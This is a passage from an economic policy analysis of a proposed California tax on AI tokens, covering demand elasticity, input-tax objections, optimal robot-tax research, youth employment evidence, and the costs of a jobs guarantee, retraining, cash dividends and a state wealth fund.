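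Businesses would then pass on as much of the tax as they could to their customers. If AI makes up 1% of a supermarket's costs, a 3% tax would add 0.03%, or 3 cents on a $100 grocery bill. Local supermarkets could raise their prices by that much because their competitors would owe the tax too. A California software company with rivals in Texas could not raise its prices as easily, so its owners and workers would bear more of the cost.

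### How much less AI businesses would buy

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available estimates of how AI buyers respond to price. It compares companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, day by day. Holding the model constant matters because better models cost more and also attract more customers, which would distort a simple comparison of prices and sales. When a host charged 10% more than its rivals, it sold about 11% fewer tokens.

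That figure overstates how much a tax would reduce AI use, since customers can avoid one host's price increase by switching to another. If every host owed the tax, customers could avoid it only by using less AI or running models themselves. Part of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter automatically sending some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market's response to be substantially smaller, at least in the short run.

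*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise describes overall demand as inelastic (D is below 1). Hobbyists and software developers were much more sensitive to cost than large companies with essential tasks. Even these results may exaggerate how much ordinary businesses would respond, because Zhang and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers the most price-sensitive part of the market. If D is 0.5 and buyers pay the whole tax, a 3% tax would reduce business use by about 1.5%.

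The response could be larger over several years, because companies need time to decide which work to give to AI. Cheaper tokens have encouraged them to attempt bigger jobs and, as a result, analysts quoted in Fortune (2026) said, "The bill stays stubbornly high." A lasting tax would make some of those jobs not worth attempting.

Businesses also respond by changing models. Ramp's data show that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. AI companies had cut some prices, but customers had also moved to cheaper models, and some employers had begun steering staff away from the most expensive ones. These shifts show that many firms watch their AI bills closely, but the fall in the average price can't be used to measure the elasticity, because switching to cheaper models itself lowers that average.

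A percentage tax would not change the choice between models, but a per-unit tax would push businesses back toward expensive ones. On the mix of input and output used earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5 before tax, but would cost 22 times as much with a tax of 50 cents per million tokens. Some firms would stop using the small model for simple work it does well.

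A tax at Cuban's 50-cent limit would add 74% to the Ramp average price of 68 cents per million tokens. That is a larger increase than at the prices used earlier, because the Ramp average is below even the $1 in the low revenue case.

### Taxing what businesses buy

Most economists would object to Steyer's tax because it falls on business inputs, the things firms buy to make their own products. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax these purchases even when all its other taxes do some damage. Korinek and Lockwood apply this result to AI.

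Suppose a firm can process a batch of invoices with AI for $100, or with older software and a part-time clerk for $102. A 3% tax raises the cost of AI to $103, so the firm chooses the older method. The job now uses $2 more of labor and equipment than it needs to, and the government collects nothing. If the government instead taxed the firm's finished product, the tax would be the same with either method, and the firm would still use AI because it is cheaper.

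Taxes on inputs can also stack up. Say a model company sells $100 of tokens to a startup, which adds $100 of its own work and sells an AI research tool to a law firm. With a 3% tax on every AI sale, the startup pays $103 for its tokens and charges $203 before tax for the tool. Another 3% brings the law firm's bill to $209.09. A large company that used its own model to build the same tool would charge $206 including tax. The startup's customer pays $3.09 more in tax for an identical product, which gives large companies an advantage.

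A state could avoid this by taxing only the original sale of tokens. But the startup's price would still include the $3, and if a later product were subject to ordinary sales tax, customers would pay that tax on top of the token tax. A VAT prevents this stacking by refunding businesses the tax on their purchases.

Because of these problems, Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use. Voters are more likely to accept Steyer's tax on businesses than a tax on consumers, because they would notice a tax on their chatbot subscriptions but not a few cents added to the price of their groceries.

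How much the objection matters depends on the tax rate. The table shows the effect of a tax on $10 billion of AI sales, assuming that D is 1 and buyers pay the whole tax. The lost value is the benefit businesses would have gained from the AI use they give up, minus the cost of providing it.

| Tax as a share of the price | Revenue | Lost value | Lost value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
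| 3% | $291 million | $4 million | 1.5 cents |
| 10% | $909 million | $44 million | 4.8 cents |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | $721 million | 22 cents |
| 100% | $5 billion | $1.9 billion | 39 cents |

Businesses lose little at low tax rates because they give up only the uses that were barely worth the price, but at high rates they also give up valuable ones. The calculation leaves out stacking and any benefits of AI to people other than the buyer, so the true losses could be several times larger. Even then, a 3% tax would be a fairly cheap way to raise money. The objection is much stronger against Cuban's proposed tax of 50 cents per million tokens, which would more than double the price of the cheapest models.

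### When economists would tax a machine

Some economists who accept Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning still support a small tax on automation. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. If the government could identify all the routine workers, it could leave automation untaxed and compensate them directly. In practice it can't identify them, because it can observe people's earnings but not how much they are able to earn.

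The government can give only limited help to low earners, because better-paid workers can cut their hours to qualify. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours a week, while an engineer earns $80 an hour. If the government gives $200 a week to anyone who earns $800 a week, as the clerk does, the engineer can work ten hours and collect it too. A robot tax raises the clerk's wage relative to the engineer's, because firms need more clerks and fewer people who work with robots. The engineer then has to work longer to match the clerk's income, so the government can offer clerks more before engineers cut their hours to collect it.

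In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. The tax helps older workers, who chose their occupations before automation became cheap and cannot retrain. Younger workers can still choose, and supporting wages for routine work for too long would discourage them from learning other skills. The economists argued on VoxEU that earlier economic changes were often slow enough for older people to keep their jobs while their children adapted, but that automation might happen too fast for that.

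In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning reached a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how robots work. They began with robots' measured effects on wages at different income levels. One study they used found that an extra robot per 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. They then calculated a robot tax that would add to what the income tax already does to reduce inequality. It came to between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT News' *Should we tax robots?*. The rate could fall as robots spread, since each additional one might affect wages less. Werning called supporters of a steep tax "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

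These rates apply to industrial robots and similar machines, but they are the best available guide to how large a token tax would be justified. Amodei's 3% is within their range. At Ramp's average price of 68 cents per million tokens, a tax of 1% to 5.1% would be 0.7 to 3.5 cents, a small fraction of Cuban's 50 cents.

The case for taxing AI is weaker than the case for taxing robots in one respect. In both the robot model and the AI model, the reason for the tax is that machines widen the gap between low-paid and high-paid workers. But AI competes with many well-paid office workers, and *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) cites evidence that it has narrowed wage gaps so far. In that paper's model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which the introduction suggests could happen soon.

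Rebelo and colleagues also want a tax that shrinks and then ends, while Steyer's fund needed deposits for decades. They warn that a government would always be tempted to extend the tax to help whoever held routine jobs at the time. They reject Gates's argument that the tax should replace lost income tax, because in their model automation increases total tax revenue.

Korinek and Lockwood mention another exception to their own advice, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. When compensating people who lose out is costly, a tax can encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek and Lockwood say this could apply to tokens. But a uniform token tax would encourage this only weakly, because it would tax a tutor's AI assistant and an AI tutor at the same rate. It would also stop working once machines had made most labor nearly worthless.

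### Tokens, jobs and payroll taxes

Critics often complain that tokens measure the wrong thing. *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) includes the economist David Friedman's objection that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis, and that many tokens have nothing to do with work.

He is right, but taxing job losses directly would be harder. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a progressive think tank, considers that option. Job losses to AI are clear when a call center replaces its staff with chatbots, but not when a law firm hires fewer paralegals after buying AI tools. A new company that never employed anybody would escape a tax on layoffs. ITEP doesn't recommend any one tax. It says a token tax might be relatively easy to administer, but it worries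 about taxing a unit that AI companies define themselves.

Friedman's complaint is close to decisive if the tax is meant to discourage layoffs. If it is meant to raise money, it doesn't have to track lost jobs. A percentage tax would also answer some of his complaint, because the price of tokens is a rough measure of what they are worth to the buyer.

ITEP and the Tax Foundation disagree about whether existing law already favors machines. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who costs $500,000 over ten years. A firm can deduct the machine's full price in the first year, even if it borrows the money and repays it over ten years, but it has to deduct the employee's pay year by year. Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation, sees this as equal treatment, as described earlier.

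ITEP and Muresianu are each right about different purchases. A firm that pays cash for the machine deducts the cost when it pays, as it does with wages. A firm that borrows gets its deductions long before it repays the loan. With a 21% tax and a 5% interest rate, the early deductions are worth about $20,000. ITEP would remove this advantage by limiting deductions for interest and spreading those for equipment over its useful life. Muresianu would keep full deductions for both labor and equipment and tax AI companies' profits through the corporate tax.

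But the dispute matters more to a company that owns data centers than to one that buys tokens to run a call center. The token buyer deducts tokens as it pays for them, just as it deducts wages, but it owes payroll tax only on the wages. On a clerk's $50,000 salary, that tax is 7.65%, or $3,825. Weinberg's proposed 10% surcharge, which was meant to roughly match employers' payroll taxes, would add $5,000 to the price of $50,000 of tokens, while a 3% levy would add $1,500.

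This is the best neutrality argument for taxing business AI use, but it supports only a modest percentage. It is also incomplete because part of the price of tokens pays the AI company's own employees, whose wages are already subject to payroll tax.

### Small firms and experiments

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that governments tax cigarettes because they want people to smoke less, but that computing "is not a vice." It points out that AI already helps with medical research, translation and engineering, and that people build further inventions on it. It believes the harm from making all of those uses more expensive would far outweigh the benefit. The paper doesn't estimate how much AI use a particular tax rate would discourage.

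The most plausible part of this argument is that the tax would discourage experiments. A firm knows roughly what it saves by answering customers with AI, but not whether an untried idea will work, so it will probably cut experiments first when prices rise. The AI Daily Brief says that companies had already begun limiting AI to uses with a clear return. It also says that large firms would cope better, because they can negotiate discounts, run their own models and spread the cost of failed projects over more revenue.

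A startup that spends $10,000 testing an idea would owe $300 under a 3% tax, which would rarely deter it. A per-unit tax is more worrying because experimenters often use cheap models, and a fixed tax is a larger share of a low price. For the same reason, a per-unit tax would weigh more on large firms that get discounts. If they pay half the list price, the tax is twice as large a share of their bill. Their real advantage is that they can afford to run models in-house.

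The state could also exempt each customer's first few thousand dollars of AI spending a year. A business could collect several exemptions by using several AI companies, since each company sees only what a customer spends with it, but the lost revenue would be small. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that small firms already know how to file taxes and could often comply with a new tax more easily than with special AI regulations.

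### Moving out of California

A tax based on the customer's location would give customers, rather than AI companies, a reason to leave California. Ramp's heaviest users, the top 1% of firms, spend about $7,200 per employee each month on AI. A 3% tax would cost such a firm about $2,600 per employee a year, which is noticeable but too little to justify moving an office. If the firm paid Ramp's average price, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would cost it about $63,500 per employee a year before it adjusted its use. Many firms would move to avoid that, or at least shift the work elsewhere. Buying the tokens through an office in Nevada would be even easier, unless California taxed firms according to where their employees used the AI.

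Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that writers at the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute fear data centers will move overseas. These writers were discussing federal tax breaks for data centers and attempts to block their construction. Faivre and Cen similarly expect taxes on electricity or water to encourage companies to move their computing. A token tax based on the customer's location would not have this effect.

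### Competition with China

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, dismissed Cuban's proposal as a tax on American companies that would make foreign models more attractive. Friedman similarly argued, according to The AI Daily Brief, that customers would buy from foreign AI companies if the government collected the tax from American ones.

This would be a serious flaw in a tax that covered only American sellers. A tax based on the buyer's location would also apply when a Californian firm used DeepSeek's service. California would have trouble collecting from DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, but it could require the customer to report the purchase and pay the tax.

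If the state could collect it from everybody, a per-unit tax would help expensive American models compete with cheaper Chinese ones. Fable 5.2 costs about 46 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4 Flash at off-peak prices, and a 50-cent tax would reduce that to about 18 times. But firms could avoid the tax by downloading the DeepSeek model and running it themselves.

A low percentage tax probably wouldn't drive many of them to do so. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed models of similar measured ability, but accounted for only a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Among businesses on Ramp, 3.6% used open-weight or Chinese models in September 2026. Businesses that have turned down savings of that size are unlikely to switch to save 3%.

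Muresianu is more concerned about the whole economy falling behind. He cites Federal Reserve research that attributes part of the income gap between Europe and the United States since 2000 to lower European investment in new technology. He also blames slow adoption of software for some of Japan's stagnation, and notes that tariffs on machinery slowed American growth in the 1890s. These examples are good reasons not to obstruct a major technology for decades, but they are much less relevant to a small tax in one state.

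### Whether slower adoption would help

Some supporters want AI to spread more slowly. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason based on firms' own interests. A firm that replaces its employees saves their wages, but those employees then spend less, and other firms lose most of the resulting sales. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for firms as a group.

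If AI can do a $50,000 job for $15,000, a firm saves $35,000 by automating it. In the paper's illustrative case, the worker recovers 30% of her pay through new work or benefits, so she loses $35,000, and she would have spent half of that on her industry's products. The industry therefore loses $17,500 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that automated loses only $1,750 of this, and its rivals together lose $15,750.

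Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would tax each automated job by the amount it costs rival firms. Here that is $15,750, which is more than the AI itself costs. In their model, a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not solve the problem, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more job. Retraining helps only to the extent that it restores workers' incomes.

The result relies on strong assumptions. Few people spend half their income on the products of their own industry, unless "industry" means a large part of the economy. In the basic version, the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and output stays the same while prices fall. The measure of losses counts profits and workers' incomes but not buyers' gains from lower prices. If displaced workers quickly find jobs at similar pay, the problem disappears.

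The argument also supports a national tax on automated jobs rather than a Californian tax on tokens. Californian firms sell worldwide, and their competitors elsewhere would keep automating. To match the $15,750, the state would have to roughly double the price of AI, including AI that doesn't replace workers.

Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy quotes, expect an AI tax to slow adoption but to do "far less than its supporters hope" in other respects. But a low rate would not slow adoption much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because better models keep arriving. At that pace, a 3% tax would delay the fall in price by about nine days, and a 10% tax by about a month. A tax would have to more than triple the price of tokens to delay the fall by a year.

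## May 2026: the jobs guarantee and what the money could achieve

On May 8, 2026, Steyer tied the token tax to a more ambitious goal, promising that California would guarantee a good-paying job with benefits to every resident affected by AI. He said no other major economy had done this. The federal bill H.R. 10044 later similarly linked an AI tax to public jobs.

A jobs guarantee is a public promise of paid work to everyone in a defined group who wants it. The plan from Tom Steyer's campaign has these main parts:

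- a "California Jobs Initiative," with token tax money earmarked for the electrical grid, clean energy, housing, wildfire prevention, parks and public services
- more training and apprenticeships
- wider unemployment insurance
- an AI Worker Protection Administration, a new agency that would manage the investment in jobs and write workplace rules with unions, academics and technologists
- a strategy for industries such as semiconductors, electric car batteries and pharmaceuticals

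Steyer also promised to support jobs in health care, social services and education. He said the wealth fund would help pay for these jobs, but they are not among the projects with earmarked tax money.

The plan doesn't include a wage, a cost or a rule for who qualifies. The only number of jobs, "hundreds of thousands," is in the Steyer campaign's press release. A target like that is also different from a guarantee, which would require the state to keep paying for more jobs as AI displaces more people, even after it had reached the target.

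In March, Steyer had offered education, training and cash dividends, under a headline about giving Californians a "direct stake" in the AI boom. The May plan doesn't mention dividends, but he hadn't necessarily dropped them. The plan refers readers to the March proposal, and three weeks later Nichols was still quoting campaign text that promised "cash dividends." The May plan gave priority to jobs, which would compete with dividends for the same money.

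The biggest gap is the unclear meaning of "impacted by AI." Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on the plan alongside new figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which showed that employers blamed AI for 21,490 of 88,387 layoffs, about a quarter. An executive at the firm said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing the money for them. Someone whose employer cut her job to pay for data centers could fairly claim to be affected by AI, even if no AI does her work. So could a translator who still has clients but earns half as much. The state would need rules to decide whether people in either situation qualify.

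### Can AI replace 12% of the workforce?

Steyer misstated the findings of an MIT study when he wrote, to show that the danger is close, that it found current AI "could already replace 12 percent of the US workforce." In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. They wrote that their index "does not predict job losses" and compared it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen.

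The researchers described 923 occupations using more than 32,000 skills, then matched the skills to over 13,000 AI tools. They counted a skill as automatable if a language model could use an existing tool to perform the relevant tasks. They weighted each occupation's skills by how important and how common they were, and used wages and employment to add up the results across the economy.

Suppose an office has 100 people on equal pay who each spend 12% of their time on routine documents. If AI can write the documents, it can do 12% of the office's work by value, but it can't replace any one of the 100. The index would be 12% whether their employer cut 12 jobs and divided up the remaining work or kept everybody and got more done.

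The 11.7% could be too high or too low even as a measure of what AI can do. Chopra and colleagues counted a skill once AI had demonstrated it in a single setting, and assumed it would carry over to other occupations. But they left out robots and counted only tools in business use in 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then.

They also checked their method against real use of Anthropic's Claude. They sorted the states into three groups by exposure and again by use, and 69% of states fell in the same group both times, compared with about a third by chance. But that test used a narrower index of technology jobs, which covers only 2.2% of wages, so it does little to confirm the larger figure.

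The mistake began in the press. The campaign linked to a CNBC story instead of the study, and Fortune (2025) also reported in a headline that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the workforce. Fortune wrote that the research covered work AI could do at a competitive cost, but the study's definition of an automatable skill doesn't involve cost.

### What has happened to young workers

There is better evidence for Steyer's claim that AI will change the prospects of young people entering the job market. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

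| Group of workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| Workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups | about −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | about +10% |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

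Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the timing doesn't fit AI as the cause, because job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. Companies that stop hiring shrink slowly as people leave, so employment would have started falling after advertisements did, even without AI.

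This is a good explanation for the first year or so of the decline, but a poor one for the gap's growth from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI was also much more capable by then.

The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment had changed no differently at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms.

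Statistics Canada was more skeptical, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported in November. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That suggests the job market was weak for young people generally. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, partly because few firms had adopted it.

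AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level office jobs, but nobody has shown losses anywhere near 12% of the workforce. California pays unemployment insurance only to people with recent earnings, so a graduate who never got a first job can't claim it. Higher benefits would help workers who lose their jobs but not these graduates, for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. A jobs guarantee could include them, but they would find it very hard to prove that AI was why nobody hired them.

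### Retraining

The closest American precedent for helping workers displaced by AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost their jobs to imports or to factories moving abroad. Workers filed a petition, and government investigators decided whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. Those who qualified could get training, often for up to two years, and extended income support while they studied. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when its authorization lapsed.

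Two major studies of it reached very different conclusions. In an evaluation for the Department of Labor, Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar unemployed workers from the same areas. Participants earned less at first, as expected of people in full-time training, but they were still earning less four years later.

Benjamin Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, drew a better comparison from the fact that some investigators approved more petitions than others. Whether a worker got help therefore depended partly on who handled the case. Workers who got help because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were refused, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

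Hyman's result is more convincing, because people who choose two years of retraining may have worse prospects than people who don't, in ways that Schochet and colleagues couldn't measure. But his method also reveals a problem for Steyer. If investigators disagreed this much about whether people had lost their jobs because of imports, they would disagree even more about AI, because customs records track imports but not the use of AI.

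Ordinary job training has a weaker record. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly assigned roughly 35,000 job seekers at 28 local agencies to different levels of federal help. Some could use only basic services such as job listings, some also got one-to-one help from staff, and some could get money for training as well. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* that the one-to-one help raised earnings, but adding money for training brought no further gain within 30 months. Many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, so the experiment measured the value of somewhat more training rather than of training compared with none.

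Sector-based programs have done much better. They choose an industry that is hiring, work out with employers which skills it needs, screen applicants, train them for a recognized certificate and help them find a job. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials in which such programs raised earnings by 12% to 34%. Participants gained mainly by moving into better-paid occupations. The programs in one set of trials, WorkAdvance, cost $5,200 to $6,700 per person.

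Year Up, which serves people aged 18 to 24, costs more but may be the best match for the young workers in the Stanford data. It combines six months of classes with a six-month internship. In a randomized trial, it raised earnings by roughly $7,000 a year, and the gains lasted at least five years. It cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half of that in return for the interns.

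California might not get the same results for everyone. The programs turn away many applicants, and they work partly because the employers they supply want more staff. The trials also took place before ChatGPT was released, and several of the most successful programs trained people for technical support and office jobs that AI can now partly do. A new program would need to train people for other occupations, such as nursing or electrical work, and that training often takes years.

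### Guaranteed jobs

The best modern test of a jobs guarantee is in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, whose old factory district, Marienthal, was the subject of a famous 1930s study of mass unemployment. In October 2020, the regional employment service began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for about a year or more. Participants first had eight weeks of preparation, including counseling. Some then took subsidized jobs with private employers, and others joined a new social enterprise doing work such as gardening, carpentry and renovation. Both groups earned at least the wage set by collective agreements, and anyone who declined a job kept their benefits.

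Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner (2023) evaluated the program in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*. They paired similar people among the first 62 participants and randomly chose one from each pair to start about four months earlier. They also compared the town with similar towns that had no guarantee. Participants had higher incomes, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose, and they felt more secure. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, without an obvious loss of other jobs.

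Those results are encouraging for people who have been out of work for a long time, but they are much weaker evidence about a laid-off programmer who used to earn $120,000, or about a program thousands of times larger. A federal program under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act paid for about 750,000 public jobs at its peak in 1978, but some local governments used the money for workers they would have employed anyway. California could easily repeat this mistake by hiring park staff with token tax money while cutting the ordinary parks budget.

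Steyer didn't specify a wage, so the following example assumes $25 an hour for full-time work, well above the state's minimum wage of $16.90. The percentages for benefits and overhead are also assumptions.

| Item | Cost per worker, per year |
|---|---|
| Wages ($25 × 2,080 hours) | $52,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits, at 30% of wages | $15,600 |
| Supervision, tools and administration, at 15% of wages and benefits | $10,140 |
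| Total | $77,740 |

Employing 100,000 people at $25 an hour would cost about $7.8 billion a year, or $5.3 billion at the minimum wage. A 3% token tax that raised $300 million a year would pay for about 3,900 of the jobs at $25 an hour, and even the high-case revenue of $1.1 billion would pay for only about 14,000. The guarantee would also need a lot of money for materials, such as transformers and cable for grid upgrades.

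If 12% of California's roughly 18 million payroll jobs disappeared, and everyone who lost one accepted the offer, the guarantee would cost about $168 billion a year, which is more than half the state budget. The state could not afford that, though Steyer used the 12% figure to argue for the program.

The tax would bring in more money as AI replaced more people, but far too little to pay for a guaranteed job for each of them. At a 3% rate, the firm in the earlier example that replaces a $50,000 employee with $15,000 of AI would pay $450 a year in token tax. The state would need the tax from about 170 such replacements to pay for one guaranteed job.

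The net cost to the public would be lower than $77,740 per worker, because people with jobs pay taxes and need less help. In Marienthal, a place in the program cost about €30,000 a year, close to what the Austrian government was already losing in benefits and missing tax revenue for each unemployed person. California would recover much less. Most of the payroll and income tax on the new wages would go to the federal government, and the state's unemployment benefits were already low, at no more than $450 a week in 2025. The work would also have value, especially if it produced housing that people could rent.

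Care work would be the fastest way to create many jobs, since it needs little equipment and the state's aging population needs more of it. But the state already helps pay hundreds of thousands of home care workers, many of whom earn less than $25 an hour. They would reasonably ask for the same pay as the new workers, and their raises could cost more than the new jobs. Grid and building work pays better, but an apprentice electrician usually trains for four or five years before qualifying.

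### Cash payments

Cash is simpler, because the state doesn't need to create jobs or decide who lost one to AI. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent American trial. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. All participants were 21 to 40 when they joined and had low or moderate household incomes.

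*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that people who got the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, so they kept most of the benefit of the $12,000 a year. The money did not lead them to better jobs on average, so while cash helps people pay their bills, it does not replace a program that moves them into better-paid work.

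Alaska's experience is closer to what Steyer proposed in March. Its Permanent Fund has paid a dividend to nearly every resident, including children, since 1982. The amount has ranged from $331 to $3,284 and was $1,000 in 2025. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that people spend their dividends locally, which creates enough jobs to offset some people choosing to work less.

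California would struggle to copy this because it has so many more people. Alaska's fund holds about $80 billion for some 740,000 residents, or more than $100,000 each. At a 4% return, a fund that paid every Californian $1,000 a year would need $1 trillion.

The next table compares what $300 million a year could buy, using the costs above.

| Use of the money | Cost per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
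| Guaranteed job at $25 an hour | $77,740 a year | 3,900 |
| Year Up, if the state paid the full cost | $28,000 once | 10,700 |
| Cash at the OpenResearch rate | $12,000 a year | 25,000 |
| Training like WorkAdvance | about $6,000 once | 50,000 |
| Equal dividend for all residents | $7.50 a year | 40 million |

Sector-based training looks like the best use of a few hundred million dollars. It is cheap enough to reach a useful number of people, and several randomized trials support it. A jobs guarantee would do more for each person it reached, but the state could not guarantee jobs on that budget because it would have to turn most people away.

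### Spending the money or investing it

All of these figures assume that the state spends the tax revenue as it arrives instead of investing it through the fund. Under the May plan, the revenue would "support the creation" of the fund, but Steyer would also earmark token tax money for construction and other projects. Any revenue the state invests would leave less to spend on those projects now.

The table compares the two approaches for $300 million a year. In the second, the fund earns 4% above inflation and pays out all of that return every year.

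| Number of yearly deposits | Yearly spending if the state spends the tax at once | Yearly spending if it invests the tax | Size of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $300 million | $60 million | $1.5 billion |
| 10 | $300 million | $120 million | $3 billion |
| 25 | $300 million | $300 million | $7.5 billion |
| 50 | $300 million | $600 million | $15 billion |

The yearly payments from a pure investment fund would take 25 years to match what the state could have spent each year from the start, and their total would take about 50 years to catch up. But the payments would continue even if the tax ended. The $60 million available after five years would pay for fewer than 800 guaranteed jobs, so the fund could not support the May plan during Steyer's time as governor.

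Existing funds have rules to stop politicians from spending too much in good years. Norway's government aims to spend about 3% of its fund each year, its estimate of the fund's long-run return after inflation. The money goes into the national budget, and residents get no dividend. Alaska's legislature can take 5% of its fund's average value over five earlier years, which softens the effect of a bad year. If a $10 billion fund lost a fifth of its value in one year, 5% of its current value would fall from $500 million to $400 million, but 5% of the five-year average would fall only to $480 million.

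Such rules don't settle who gets the money. Alaska once paid dividends by a formula, but since 2016 its politicians have usually paid less than the formula set and spent the rest on public services. California's politicians would likewise argue over the split every year if one fund had to support dividends, schools and a jobs guarantee.

Norway and Alaska save because their oil will run out. Revenue from a tax on AI use might grow each year, which weakens that reason to save. Korinek and Lockwood give a better one, which is that a fund serves as insurance. Shares in AI companies would suit that purpose because they would probably be worth most when workers were worst off. A fund that held them would lose a lot if the AI boom collapsed, but the state would then have fewer displaced workers to help.

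Steyer could have combined the two approaches by having the fund lend money to projects that would repay it. Apartments produce rent, and electricity customers pay for grid upgrades through their bills, so loans for either could create jobs now and leave the fund with an asset. Parks and wildfire prevention would save the state money or improve people's lives, but neither they nor most care work would pay the fund a return.

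## The route to law in California and the June 2026 primary

Steyer could have put a token tax on the ballot without becoming governor, because any Californian can propose a state tax by collecting enough signatures. The measures on multistate companies and cigarettes reached voters this way in 2012 and 2016, when Steyer held no office. A governor can sign or veto tax bills and call a special election, but only the legislature or a petition can place a measure on the ballot.

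The table shows the routes to a state tax. Its signature counts are for the 2026 ballot. The counts for 2028 depend on the number of votes cast for governor this November.

| Route | What it takes | Public vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law passed by the legislature | Two-thirds of both houses and the governor's signature | None |
| Constitutional amendment from the legislature | Two-thirds of both houses | More than half |
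| Petition to change ordinary law | 546,651 signatures (5% of the last vote for governor) | More than half |
| Petition to amend the constitution | 874,641 signatures (8%) | More than half |

The two-thirds rule for tax laws comes from Proposition 13, the 1978 measure best known for limiting property taxes. The rule would not have been much of an obstacle to Steyer if his party had agreed with him. *New Report*, a So Does It Matter blog post hostile to higher taxes, points out that Democrats held more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses and could raise taxes without asking voters.

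The wealth fund is harder to create than the tax. California's constitution bars the legislature from letting the state own shares in companies, with exceptions such as public pension funds. A fund could probably lend money for apartments without an amendment, but voters would almost certainly have had to amend the constitution for the public to own part of the AI industry, as Steyer wanted.

A ballot initiative would also have been slow. Initiatives normally go before voters only in November of even-numbered years. If Steyer had taken office in January 2027 and then started collecting signatures, the vote would have been in November 2028 unless he called a special election, and the first revenue would have arrived in the third year of his term.

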